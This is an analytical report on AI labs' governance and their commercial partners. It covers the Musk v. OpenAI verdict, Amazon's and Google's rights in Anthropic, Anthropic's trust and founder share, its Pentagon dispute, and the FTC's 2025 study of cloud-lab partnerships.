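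Helen Toner, who was also a director in January 2023, said in a video deposition that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. "I was used to the board not being informed about things," she said. She testified that OpenAI released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023 without a review by the safety board it shared with Microsoft, and that Altman had told directors it did not need one. Her complaints about safety and product launches make it plausible that directors also knew too little about Microsoft's rights, but nobody is reported to have testified to that.

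### A verdict about timing

Musk sued in August 2024. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and, under the January ruling, two years to bring the unjust enrichment claim, both counted from when he discovered the alleged wrong or had reason to discover it. The charitable trust claim was therefore on time only if that happened after August 2021, and the unjust enrichment claim only if it happened after August 2022.

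Musk said he realised what had happened only when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion deal. His account had some support. Altman had told him in March 2019 that investors in the new subsidiary "should never expect a profit", and there was no evidence that Altman had told him how high the cap on returns was or how much the nonprofit had transferred. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* also reports Musk's argument that the 2023 investment removed the caps, but Microsoft's returns remained under a cap that rose over time.

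OpenAI had the stronger documentary evidence. Altman had sent Musk the subsidiary's terms in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Microsoft's first investment became public in July 2019. Musk testified that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and OpenAI could also point to his 2020 tweet.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims at once, including the one against Microsoft, and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding".

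Reports differ on what the jury decided about Microsoft. Law360 wrote that jurors did not need to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, while GeekWire and Daily Journal wrote that they also rejected that claim as filed too late. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the verdict form contained answers only about time limits. On either account, the jury made no finding about what Microsoft knew or whether it had helped anyone breach a trust.

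The jury also did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI's leaders had breached it. Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality". It did leave the merits open, but time limits serve a purpose in a case like this, because investors had put billions of dollars into a structure he could have challenged years earlier.

A ruling on the merits might not have revealed much about OpenAI's mission either. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety and said that the trial was not about whether AI damages humanity. To win, Musk would have had to show that OpenAI broke the terms of his gifts, and he might have lost only because the gifts had no terms.

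Microsoft made $10 billion of its $13 billion in investments after August 2021, yet the jury found the claims late. Jurors did not give reasons, but they may have seen the 2023 deal as a continuation of something Musk already knew about. If other courts reason this way, a donor who does not challenge an investor's modest initial rights could lose the chance to challenge much broader ones later.

### The appeal and the antitrust claims

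Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. DW reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested Musk would have difficulty, because the date on which he should have known of the alleged breach is a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a decision on an appeal.

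Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, which include restraint of trade, may still go ahead. In July 2026 he won an order that could lead the court to consider them, although the judge was sceptical, according to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026). The claims could test Microsoft's exclusivity terms more directly than the charity case did. But they concern harm to competition, so even a win for Musk would not establish that the partnership had harmed OpenAI's mission.

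### Who can enforce a lab's mission

The January 2026 ruling that let Musk sue may matter more to other labs than the verdict. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court extended the right to people with a special interest in the trust, such as trustees. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, for not properly filling a professorship the donor had endowed.

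OpenAI argued that California had never given donors a general right to sue. It also pointed out that Musk had given most of the money through other charities, which legally owned it once he gave it. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments. She wrote that denying Musk standing because he had used an intermediary would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. Her decision does not bind other judges, and an appeals court could disagree with it.

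Even if the ruling stands, donors are in a weak position. They must have given for a specific purpose and must sue in time, but they may not know what the lab has promised its investors. Microsoft's 2021 investment, for example, went undisclosed for a long time. A donor may also have motives besides the mission, as OpenAI said of Musk, who owned a competitor.

*Attorneys general* can act without having donated anything. They can demand documents and negotiate before a deal closes, and in 2025 those of California and Delaware won conditions on OpenAI's restructuring without a trial. But they can also decline a case. In April 2025 California's attorney general refused to make Musk a "relator", a private person who sues on the state's behalf, according to OpenAI's court filing *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The conditions the office later obtained bind OpenAI but not Microsoft.

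A plaintiff who wants to hold the commercial partner liable for a past breach has to prove that the partner knew of the breach and helped. Contractual assurances like those OpenAI gave Microsoft make this difficult. Still, Gonzalez Rogers found that Microsoft's internal emails and meeting notes were enough to justify a trial, so a partner that writes down its doubts and invests anyway takes some legal risk.

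*Directors* are best placed to act early, because they can read a contract before the lab signs it and refuse to approve it. The 1964 decision also lets people who manage a charity sue over its misuse. But directors who have approved a contract are unlikely to challenge it in court, and a dissenting minority would have to sue its colleagues. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, more than a year before Microsoft's first investment.

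## Amazon's and Google's rights in Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to avoid OpenAI's difficulties with Microsoft by selling its commercial partners nonvoting shares. Microsoft could block a restructuring of OpenAI because it had contributed most of the outside money. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but neither can elect a director, and no published term lets either of them veto a merger or a new class of shares. Both companies also rent computing capacity to Anthropic, sell its models and have agreed to provide more money, so nonvoting shares remove only some of their potential influence.

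### What Google had obtained by 2024

The fullest public account of Google's early rights is the Competition and Markets Authority's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Google had bought non-voting shares in several rounds and lent money through convertible notes, which would turn into non-voting shares in certain circumstances. Google supplied computing and sold Anthropic's models through Vertex AI, its cloud service for AI developers, but neither arrangement was exclusive.

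The 2022 side letter, which the companies updated in August 2024, contained Google's more unusual rights. It let Google consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on "significant business issues". The CMA listed two other rights in the letter but redacted both at the companies' request, along with an example of a significant business issue.

Court filings that The New York Times obtained in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could not own more than 15%. Google had no voting rights, board seat or board observer.

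### Why the CMA found no material influence

Google had no votes or board seat in Anthropic. The CMA accepted that consultation rights could in principle help an investor influence a lab's commercial policy. But other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Several of them, including Amazon, had enough expertise that Anthropic had no obvious reason to give Google's advice special weight.

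Having other investors is reassuring only where the investors disagree. Amazon and Google would want different things if Anthropic were choosing between their chips, but they would probably give much the same advice on whether to buy more computing power or release a model sooner.

The evidence on supply was stronger. Anthropic bought computing from both companies, mainly Amazon, and sold its models through Amazon's cloud, through Google and directly to customers. It was still raising money from a range of investors. The CMA found that the terms of the computing, distribution and funding agreements did not give Google material influence, for example by requiring its consent to a course of action. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI did contain consent provisions, probably the most important difference between the two partnerships.

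The CMA also read the companies' internal documents. Google and Anthropic were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests. In the Microsoft inquiry, similar documents had contradicted what the companies told the CMA. This contrast is fairly good evidence that Google had less influence over Anthropic than Microsoft had over OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that Google had none, since documents rarely show that a company avoided a plan because it expected an investor to object. The CMA's guidance allows for this problem by treating a company's reduced appetite for a strategy that might upset an investor as a possible sign of influence.

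### What the UK left undecided about Amazon

The CMA closed its inquiry into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic on 27 September 2024, about two months before the Google decision. It found that the deal was too small for it to review. Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the two companies' combined share of supply in the UK did not meet the share-of-supply test. The CMA therefore left open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

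Amazon was more likely than Google to have influence over Anthropic. By then it had invested $4 billion and was Anthropic's primary cloud provider, and Anthropic had agreed to build future models on Amazon's chips. The CMA's reasons for clearing Google would have been less convincing for Amazon, since a lab risks less by annoying its second supplier than its first. When the CMA later cited Amazon's presence as a reason to doubt Google's influence, it had not assessed how much influence Amazon itself had.

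The deal would probably now meet the UK's turnover test for merger review. The threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. If only 1% of that came from the UK, Anthropic's UK turnover would be more than twice the threshold. The CMA would still need new grounds for a review, such as evidence that Amazon had recently acquired material influence for the first time.

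### The US request that Google sell its stake

On 20 November 2024, the day after the CMA issued its Google decision, the US Department of Justice asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies that could compete with its search engine, which would have included its stake in Anthropic. The request was part of the government's case over Google's illegal monopoly in search and was meant to protect competition rather than Anthropic's independence.

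Anthropic opposed the idea, telling the court in February 2025 that losing Google's investment would give an advantage to OpenAI and Microsoft. On 7 March the department dropped the request because it had seen evidence that a ban on AI investments could have unintended consequences. It asked instead that Google notify the government before making new AI investments.

A forced sale of 14% of its shares would have worried almost any company, because it might have lowered the share price and made the next funding round harder, so Anthropic's opposition is not clear evidence that it depended on Google. Even after selling every share, Google could have remained one of Anthropic's main chip suppliers, so a sale would not have ended this more practical kind of dependence.

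### What the partners own after the public offering

Seven companies bought about 313 million non-voting shares for $26.0 billion alongside Anthropic's public offering in November 2026. They were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners (Anthropic 2026). Amazon did not take part but remained the largest shareholder among the partners, with 14.6% of the company to Google's 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026). These percentages leave out extra shares that Anthropic sold to its underwriters, which reduced both stakes slightly.

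Amazon's stake is worth roughly $200 billion at the offering price, based on a figure in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that equates 846.8 million shares with about 5% of the company. Fortune reported that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its investment in the first quarter of 2026. A stake this large gives Amazon a strong reason to want Anthropic to keep growing quickly and to avoid damaging it, which makes an outright threat to withdraw computing less believable.

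Amazon and Google hold Class N shares in Anthropic. These shares carry the same financial rights as the Class A shares that the public bought but have no votes "except as otherwise required by law", according to Anthropic's October filing. One exception is that Delaware law gives each class a separate vote on any change to the company's charter that would make that class's own rights worse. Amazon and Google probably hold most of the Class N shares, so together they could block such a change to that class's rights. This is an ordinary investor protection, and it gives them no say over what Anthropic builds or when it releases a model.

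Amazon cannot vote its Class N shares, but Class N shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. The buyer would not gain control of Anthropic, because all Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the general vote.

The partners' ownership is also limited. Google's purchase in November was subject to an ownership threshold. If the shares had taken Google over it, Anthropic would have issued fewer shares and a note for the rest of the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The threshold therefore doesn't limit how much Anthropic can owe Google. Rijo reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, which is hard to reconcile with the 14.6% it holds. The cap may apply only to certain notes, or it may count the shares differently.

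### Money with conditions attached

Much of the partners' influence now lies in when they have to pay.

| Partner | Investment | Computing Anthropic has promised to buy | Further funding, and what releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% stake | At least $110.0 billion | Up to $15 billion in credit, released by computing milestones, and an option for Amazon to invest $5 billion |
| Google | 13.4% stake | At least $121.3 billion | $10 billion, subject to conditions that include revenue targets |
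| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, announced in 2025, and a share of the 2026 private sale | At least $44.9 billion | None published |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion, announced in 2025, and a share of the 2026 private sale | No separate minimum published | None published |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion of shares | Rent on leased equipment | Up to $42 billion in notes that cover the rent |
| AMD | $2.5 billion of shares | No minimum published | Up to $2.5 billion, released as Anthropic receives and deploys AMD's chips |

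Amazon's terms come from an April 2026 agreement. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, and Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and offered up to $20 billion more, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The $20 billion seems to be the sum of the credit and the option in the table. Cape Fear Advisors, citing Amazon's quarterly report, says the milestones for the credit are deliveries of computing by Amazon. If that is right, Amazon's building schedule partly determines when Anthropic can borrow. Amazon's earlier $8 billion of convertible notes has already been converted into non-voting stock.

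Google's conditional funding depends on Anthropic's sales. A lab that needs the next payment has a reason to favour products that will bring in revenue before the next test date, as OpenAI did when it pursued Microsoft's $100 million target in 2022. Anthropic's targets are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how hard they are to meet. The public offering reduced the targets' influence. Zinner explains that Google's $10 billion share purchase counted towards money it had already promised, which cut the conditional amount from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD's purchase worked in the same way, and together the two purchases gave Anthropic $12.5 billion that no longer depends on meeting a target.

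Broadcom's contract penalises bad behaviour by Anthropic with a higher interest rate, but doesn't give Broadcom the power to forbid it. Rijo found that the notes Anthropic can issue in place of rent normally carry 9% interest a year, but 13% if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. On $10 billion of notes, three years of interest would be about $3.1 billion at the lower rate and $4.7 billion at the higher one.

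In November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's chips, and Microsoft began selling Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. Amazon probably did not welcome this, since until then a business that wanted those models from one of the three biggest clouds had to go to Amazon or Google. The deal is some evidence that Amazon could not stop Anthropic from working with Amazon's rivals. Anthropic can cancel parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft fails to deliver certain blocks of capacity (AIStockWire, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion*, 2026).

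### How much Anthropic depends on its partners

Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud companies' online marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, EconoTimes reported. For these sales, the cloud company bills the customer, takes its fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

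Cloud marketplaces accounted for 44% of Anthropic's revenue of about $33 billion over nine months, or about $14.6 billion. A cloud company could therefore put pressure on Anthropic without restricting Anthropic's computing supply, by recommending its own models to the same customers or by being slow to list a new version of Claude. Many customers would find it inconvenient to move, because they buy through the cloud company to keep their data and bills in one place. Still, customers who wanted Claude enough could buy it directly or from another cloud, and the marketplaces' share of revenue has fallen from 48% a year earlier.

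Compute dependence is harder to escape. Anthropic orders several types of chip, which gives it more bargaining power than OpenAI had when Microsoft was its only supplier. But it would have to adapt its software to move between them, as OpenAI would with Trainium. Outside money does not necessarily reduce this dependence. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been arranging about $36 billion of debt to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment. That would make Anthropic more dependent on Google's technology, though less dependent on its money.

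Anthropic's total contractual commitments come to roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026 (Zinner). If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate of about $67 billion a year, it would fall about $4 billion short of those payments, before salaries and other costs. Anthropic could easily cover that gap for a while, since it had about $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's count, and kept about $117 billion from the November share sales. It could therefore survive a pause of a year or more with much less trouble than OpenAI could. Its position would get worse as suppliers delivered more capacity, because the payments would rise even if sales did not.

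### The trust and the founders' share

Amazon and Google have no votes in Anthropic, so they cannot elect its directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and voting shareholders elect the other three.

The seven founders control that general vote. Their company, the Founder LLC, holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, Lichtenberg reported.

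Before the offering, holders of voting preferred shares elected one director to represent investors, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board, and a secret agreement listed them (loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*). This limited consent right belonged to financial investors, not to Amazon or Google. The offering put the seat under the founders' control.

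The trust has less power than its board majority suggests. Zinner notes that one of its four appointments needs an additional approval, so it can fill only three of the seven seats by itself. According to Anthropic's filing, the trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out.

The trustees choose their own successors. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. One seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That fairly describes their careers, though trustees do not need to be safety researchers to appoint directors who will listen to such researchers.

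### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, a provision it called a failsafe for an experimental structure. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI labs' safety practices, argued that the trust might therefore be powerless. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority or who counted towards it, so outsiders could not rule out that Amazon, Google and a few venture capital firms could form one.

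Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time that year that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so they would not count towards any supermajority needed to rewrite the trust's rules. This is a good reply to the worry about commercial partners, but it doesn't address the worry about other stockholders, since a venture capital fund may care as much about returns as Amazon does.

The writer known as loops read the version of Anthropic's charter in force shortly before the offering and found no way for stockholders to override the trust. Under that charter, converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. He presumed that the override was in the trust agreement, which was still private in early October. Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus later that month.

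On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees acting together have been best placed to overrule the trust since the offering. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few specified matters but no financial rights. According to Rijo, they lose these shares if they join a competitor.

This arrangement keeps the partners out, but it also leaves the trust weakest when the founders and staff agree. OpenAI's staff had to threaten mass resignation to overcome their board in 2023, whereas Anthropic's founders and staff could apparently overrule the trust by voting. The trust would be a useful check on the founders if the staff shared the trustees' concerns about safety, but a much weaker one if employees thought mainly about the value of their stock.

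An investor that wanted to weaken the trust would have to persuade the founders. Amazon and Google could use their commercial terms to help persuade them, but there is no published evidence that either company has tried.

### Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use

In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. The decision was costly, and Anthropic's partners had reason to care about the result.

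Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and wrote that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with it. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all work with the military, to choose between that work and their partnerships with Anthropic in the table above. Amodei said the following week that the formal notice covered only the use of Claude in contractors' work for the Pentagon. Amazon, Google and Microsoft told customers that they would keep offering Claude for other work.

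The evidence on what investors wanted is mixed. Reuters reported in early March, citing unnamed people, that some investors were pushing Anthropic to calm the dispute and that Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. That conversation does not establish that Amazon asked for anything. Microsoft openly supported Anthropic by filing a brief in favor of its request for a court to block the designation, but Microsoft also had a commercial reason to do so because it used Claude in its own products.

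Anthropic softened its tone but kept both limits. On 5 March Amodei apologised for a leaked memo in which he had criticised the administration, and said that Anthropic was still talking to the Pentagon. Anthropic sued four days later. Investors' pleas might have contributed to the softer tone, but so might ordinary prudence.

On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A month later a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

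None of the partners is known to have withheld money or computing power over the dispute. Amazon signed its new funding agreement in April, less than two months after the designation, and Google and Microsoft bought more shares in November, while the appeals court's ruling was still in force. If any investor pressed Anthropic to give way, Anthropic refused.

This is good evidence of independence on a question that mattered to Anthropic's mission, but it was not the hardest test. The contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue, and the limits did not reduce what Anthropic spent on computing or sold through the clouds. The partners' main risk was the government's response, which they could reduce by helping Anthropic in court as well as by urging it to settle. A harder test would be a decision to stop selling a profitable model or to buy much less computing than planned, which would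 cost Amazon and Google money directly. No disagreement between Anthropic and its partners over such a decision has become public.

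## The US Federal Trade Commission's study of three partnerships

The contracts between the labs and their investors are mostly secret, but the FTC had the power to demand them. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over documents about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. A year later, FTC staff published findings that described terms no company had disclosed, including a clause that could delay a lab's release of a new model. The staff rarely said which partnership a term came from.

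### What the FTC asked for and what it published

The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study companies without a specific law enforcement purpose. According to the FTC, each company had to produce every agreement for its partnership, including side letters. The FTC also came very close to asking whether an investor changed a lab's decisions, because it required each company to explain how much influence it had over its partner, including over decisions to launch or discontinue products, set prices and hire staff.

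The published answers contain much less detail, because the staff combined findings, removed names and blacked out parts of quotations to protect trade secrets. Many findings concern "at least one" partnership, which could mean one, two or all three. Findings about "multiple partnerships" are more useful. Anthropic was the lab in two of the three, so any term found in multiple partnerships must appear in at least one of Anthropic's.

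The companies supplied information only through September 2024. The confidential findings therefore describe the partnerships as they were before Amazon doubled its investment in Anthropic to $8 billion and before Microsoft gave up its exclusivity over OpenAI's new computing capacity.

### Advice and early notice

The staff found consultation rights like the one in Google's side letter with Anthropic. At least one partnership also gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Early notice doesn't let the company block a decision, but it gives the company time to object privately before the lab commits itself in public. The staff also wrote that one partnership gave the cloud company "input" on something, but they blacked out the subject.

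The staff added that the companies had used these rights to varying extents. This suggests that at least one company used them, but the readable text gives no example of a decision that changed as a result.

Some influence did not depend on a contract. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until March 2023, although Microsoft had not appointed him to OpenAI's board. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat in 2024, a company spokesperson said it would continue to receive information from OpenAI.

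### How the parity clause works

In an internal document, one cloud company described its "core ask" of its partner lab as getting models and updates at the same time as a competitor or service whose name FTC staff redacted. It also wanted equal features, customer support, prices, marketing and pay for salespeople. The document lists only requests, so it doesn't show what the lab agreed to.

In at least one partnership, the staff found a binding clause that stopped the lab from releasing a new model before its partner could offer it. The clause also kept the lab from attracting customers to its own API with substantially better models.

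Suppose the lab is ready to launch a model on 1 March, but the partner's engineers need another three weeks to install it on their cloud. Without the clause, the lab launches on 1 March and the partner on 22 March. With the clause, both launch on 22 March because the lab has to wait for the partner. If the partner is ready by 1 March, the clause doesn't delay the lab's launch.

A partner would usually have little reason to stall, since it would also lose sales, though it might have a reason if it were about to launch a competing model. The staff did not say whether the lab could go ahead alone after a deadline, or whether the clause had an exception for products the partner cannot or will not support, like the one in OpenAI's current agreement with Microsoft.

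### What parity could mean for a cautious release

The staff did not consider how the clause would affect safety, so what follows is inference.

A cautious lab may prefer to release a model in stages. It could start with a few hundred outside testers, then open its own API, where it can watch for misuse and shut off accounts quickly, and add other companies' clouds a month later. The clause would rule out that order. The lab would have three options:

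1. It could open both services at once, so that more people would use the model before the lab had learned anything from its own customers.
2. It could hold back both for the extra month. This is safer at first, but the lab would lose a month of revenue and would still have no experience of ordinary use when it launched.
3. It could admit the same small number of customers on each service and expand them together. This would preserve most of the benefit of a staged release, but the partner would have to cooperate.

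The clause could also delay repairs. If "updates" must reach both services together, a lab that fixed a dangerous flaw might have to wait for its partner before protecting its own users. The partner would probably want the fix just as much, though, and would waive the requirement.

The clause could do only limited harm. As the staff described it, it governs the order of releases but does not oblige the lab to release anything, so the lab could still cancel a launch or delay it everywhere. Private testing may not count as a release. The lab could apparently also withdraw a model from its own API, since the clause only stops it from releasing a model before its partner does.

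It is also unclear whether the parity clause changed any launch. In at least one case, a company told the FTC that the lab intended to put cloud platforms ahead of its own services anyway. The clause would have little effect on a lab with that plan until the lab had a model it was worried about.

### Working with other companies

Multiple partnerships restricted or set conditions on the lab's ability to work with other cloud providers or companies. Two of the three partnerships were Anthropic's, so at least one of those must have had such a term in 2024. Amazon's seems more likely than Google's, since the CMA found that Google's supply and distribution arrangements were not exclusive, though a non-exclusive arrangement can still include restrictions.

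Anthropic was less tied to a single cloud than OpenAI, but it had accepted some limits on what it could do with other companies. The published text does not show how serious those limits were.

### Money that returns to the investor

The staff used the term "circular spending" for an arrangement in which a cloud company invests in a lab and the lab promises to spend much of the money on that company's cloud. The amounts below come from press reports and company announcements that the staff collected, not from the confidential documents.

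| Partnership | Investment by January 2025 | Lab's promised spending on the partner's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any promise tied to the second $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had thus promised to pay Google more than Google had invested in it. Its commitment to Amazon would average about $800 million a year over five years.

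This arrangement makes the investment cheaper than it looks. Suppose a cloud company spends 60 cents to supply a dollar of computing. If it invests $4 billion and the lab spends all of it on the company's cloud, supplying that computing costs the company $2.4 billion. The company has then bought $4 billion of shares for a net $2.4 billion.

One of the cloud companies said publicly that separate teams had negotiated its investment and the lab's cloud contract. But the internal documents suggest that multiple companies saw investments and cloud contracts as linked.

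Circular spending barely reduces a lab's independence if the lab would have bought the same computing from the investor anyway. It matters when the lab would prefer another supplier, because much of the money is already committed. FTC staff also thought labs might accept longer commitments when these come with an investment. That is plausible, but the staff did not compare these labs with ones that had raised money separately.

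The AI Now Institute's *Investigate Circular Spending Deals Across the AI Supply Chain* asks federal authorities to determine when such deals become fraudulent "round-tripping", meaning sham trades that inflate a company's reported results. The FTC's staff made no such accusation, and a lab that uses the computing it buys is not making a sham trade.

### Access to models and methods

Multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the lab's core technology, sometimes with rights to test or sell it. For Anthropic's partners, this access may mean little more than hosting Claude for their customers. Other findings concern how a lab builds its models, which is more sensitive.

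One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. One document listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the partners might share. At least one cloud company could see the outputs of its lab's models and planned to train its own models on them. One respondent called employees embedded at the other company "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

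The labs had reason to worry about what their partners could learn from them. A cloud company wrote that its partner lab "continues to feel competitive threat" from it, and another document mentioned the risk of partners "cloning" a lab's research. As a partner learns more, it needs the lab less, which weakens the lab's position in every later negotiation. Holding a model back for safety reasons could also achieve less if the partner could soon build something similar. The FTC staff did not discuss that possibility, and they documented plans to use the labs' knowledge more often than the results of doing so.

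### The cost of changing chips

The need to adapt software when changing chips extends beyond Amazon's Trainium. CUDA, the software platform that most developers use with Nvidia's chips, works only on those chips, and Amazon's equivalent, Neuron, works only on Amazon's. Amazon and Google also rent their own chips only through their own clouds, so a lab that relies on those chips has to replace its chips and its cloud provider together.

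The staff cited OpenAI's transfer to Azure as an example of how long a move can take. OpenAI agreed to it in July 2019, and a change to its public code labelled "move to azure" is dated December 2020, 17 months later. This is weak evidence of how difficult a move is, because the change was to the code for GPT-2, by then an old model that OpenAI had little reason to move quickly. Anthropic now uses several kinds of chip, so a large lab can evidently afford to support more than one. But this will not help much in a dispute with a supplier unless the lab has done the work before the dispute begins.

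### What the staff did not claim

The staff wrote that they had not assessed whether anyone had acted illegally. They said their work was not a legal or economic analysis, and they had not gathered evidence from competitors or customers. They studied competition and did not ask whether a partner had weakened a lab's mission, shortened its safety testing or influenced what research it published.

In the FTC's press release, Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said the findings showed how such deals can tie companies to one supplier, expose confidential information and keep start-ups from getting what they need to build AI. She was less careful than the staff, who had mostly said that these things might happen. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, by contrast, concluded that the study had no disturbing findings and compared it to a failed prosecution. But the staff had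 not set out to prove an offence, so the fact that they didn't find one is weak evidence about how much power the partners had.

### What the two Republican commissioners accepted

All five commissioners voted to let the staff publish on 17 January 2025. Two of them, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from Section 5, where the staff discussed the partnerships' possible effects on competition.

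Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three deals could not support predictions about the industry or even the deals themselves. He advised readers to skip Section 5 or read it with "tremendous skepticism". But he thought the company documents had added "valuable insights", and that the FTC should prevent large technology companies from controlling AI developers as a way to weaken competition from them.

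Holyoak (2025) agreed with him in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She wrote that the study left "no doubt" about the significant roles that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play in shaping AI products. She also suggested a future study of whether contracts between these companies contain terms that restrict free speech in consumer products. Her concern was censorship, but safety raises a similar question about whether a private contract between a lab and its partner changes how a model behaves for the public.

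The dissents do not dispute most of the evidence on labs' independence. The findings on consultation, parity, circular spending and access to technology are in Section 4, to which neither commissioner objected. Section 5 discusses switching costs, but the fact that Amazon's software runs only on Amazon's chips does not depend on a prediction. Ferguson's criticism applies better to the staff's suggestion that cloud companies might withhold computing from their partners' competitors.

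### What US authorities have done since

When the FTC began the study, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, warned that studying a market was no substitute for enforcement. Companies must notify the US authorities before certain large acquisitions, but Microsoft had not reported its OpenAI investment because it did not amount to control, according to Fortune (2024).

The closest thing to enforcement is a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, which Khan opened in late 2024 and Ferguson continued after replacing her as chair. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reports that about a third of the FTC's initial questions to Microsoft concerned AI. Those questions reflected a suspicion that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, which would have removed a potential competitor. In early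 2026 the FTC sent demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's rivals, mainly about how Microsoft licenses and bundles its software. By February the agency had made no final decision. The investigation could lead to limits on Microsoft, but none of the reporting on it concerns OpenAI's freedom to make its own decisions.

Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden wrote to Microsoft, Google and their partner labs in April 2025. According to Data Center Dynamics, the senators asked how much the labs had paid for cloud services and whether Google and Microsoft had exclusive rights to license the models or planned to acquire the labs. As individual senators, they could not compel an answer. Warren's office (2025) named only Google's and Microsoft's partnerships in its announcement, although Amazon had invested about three times as much in Anthropic as Google had.

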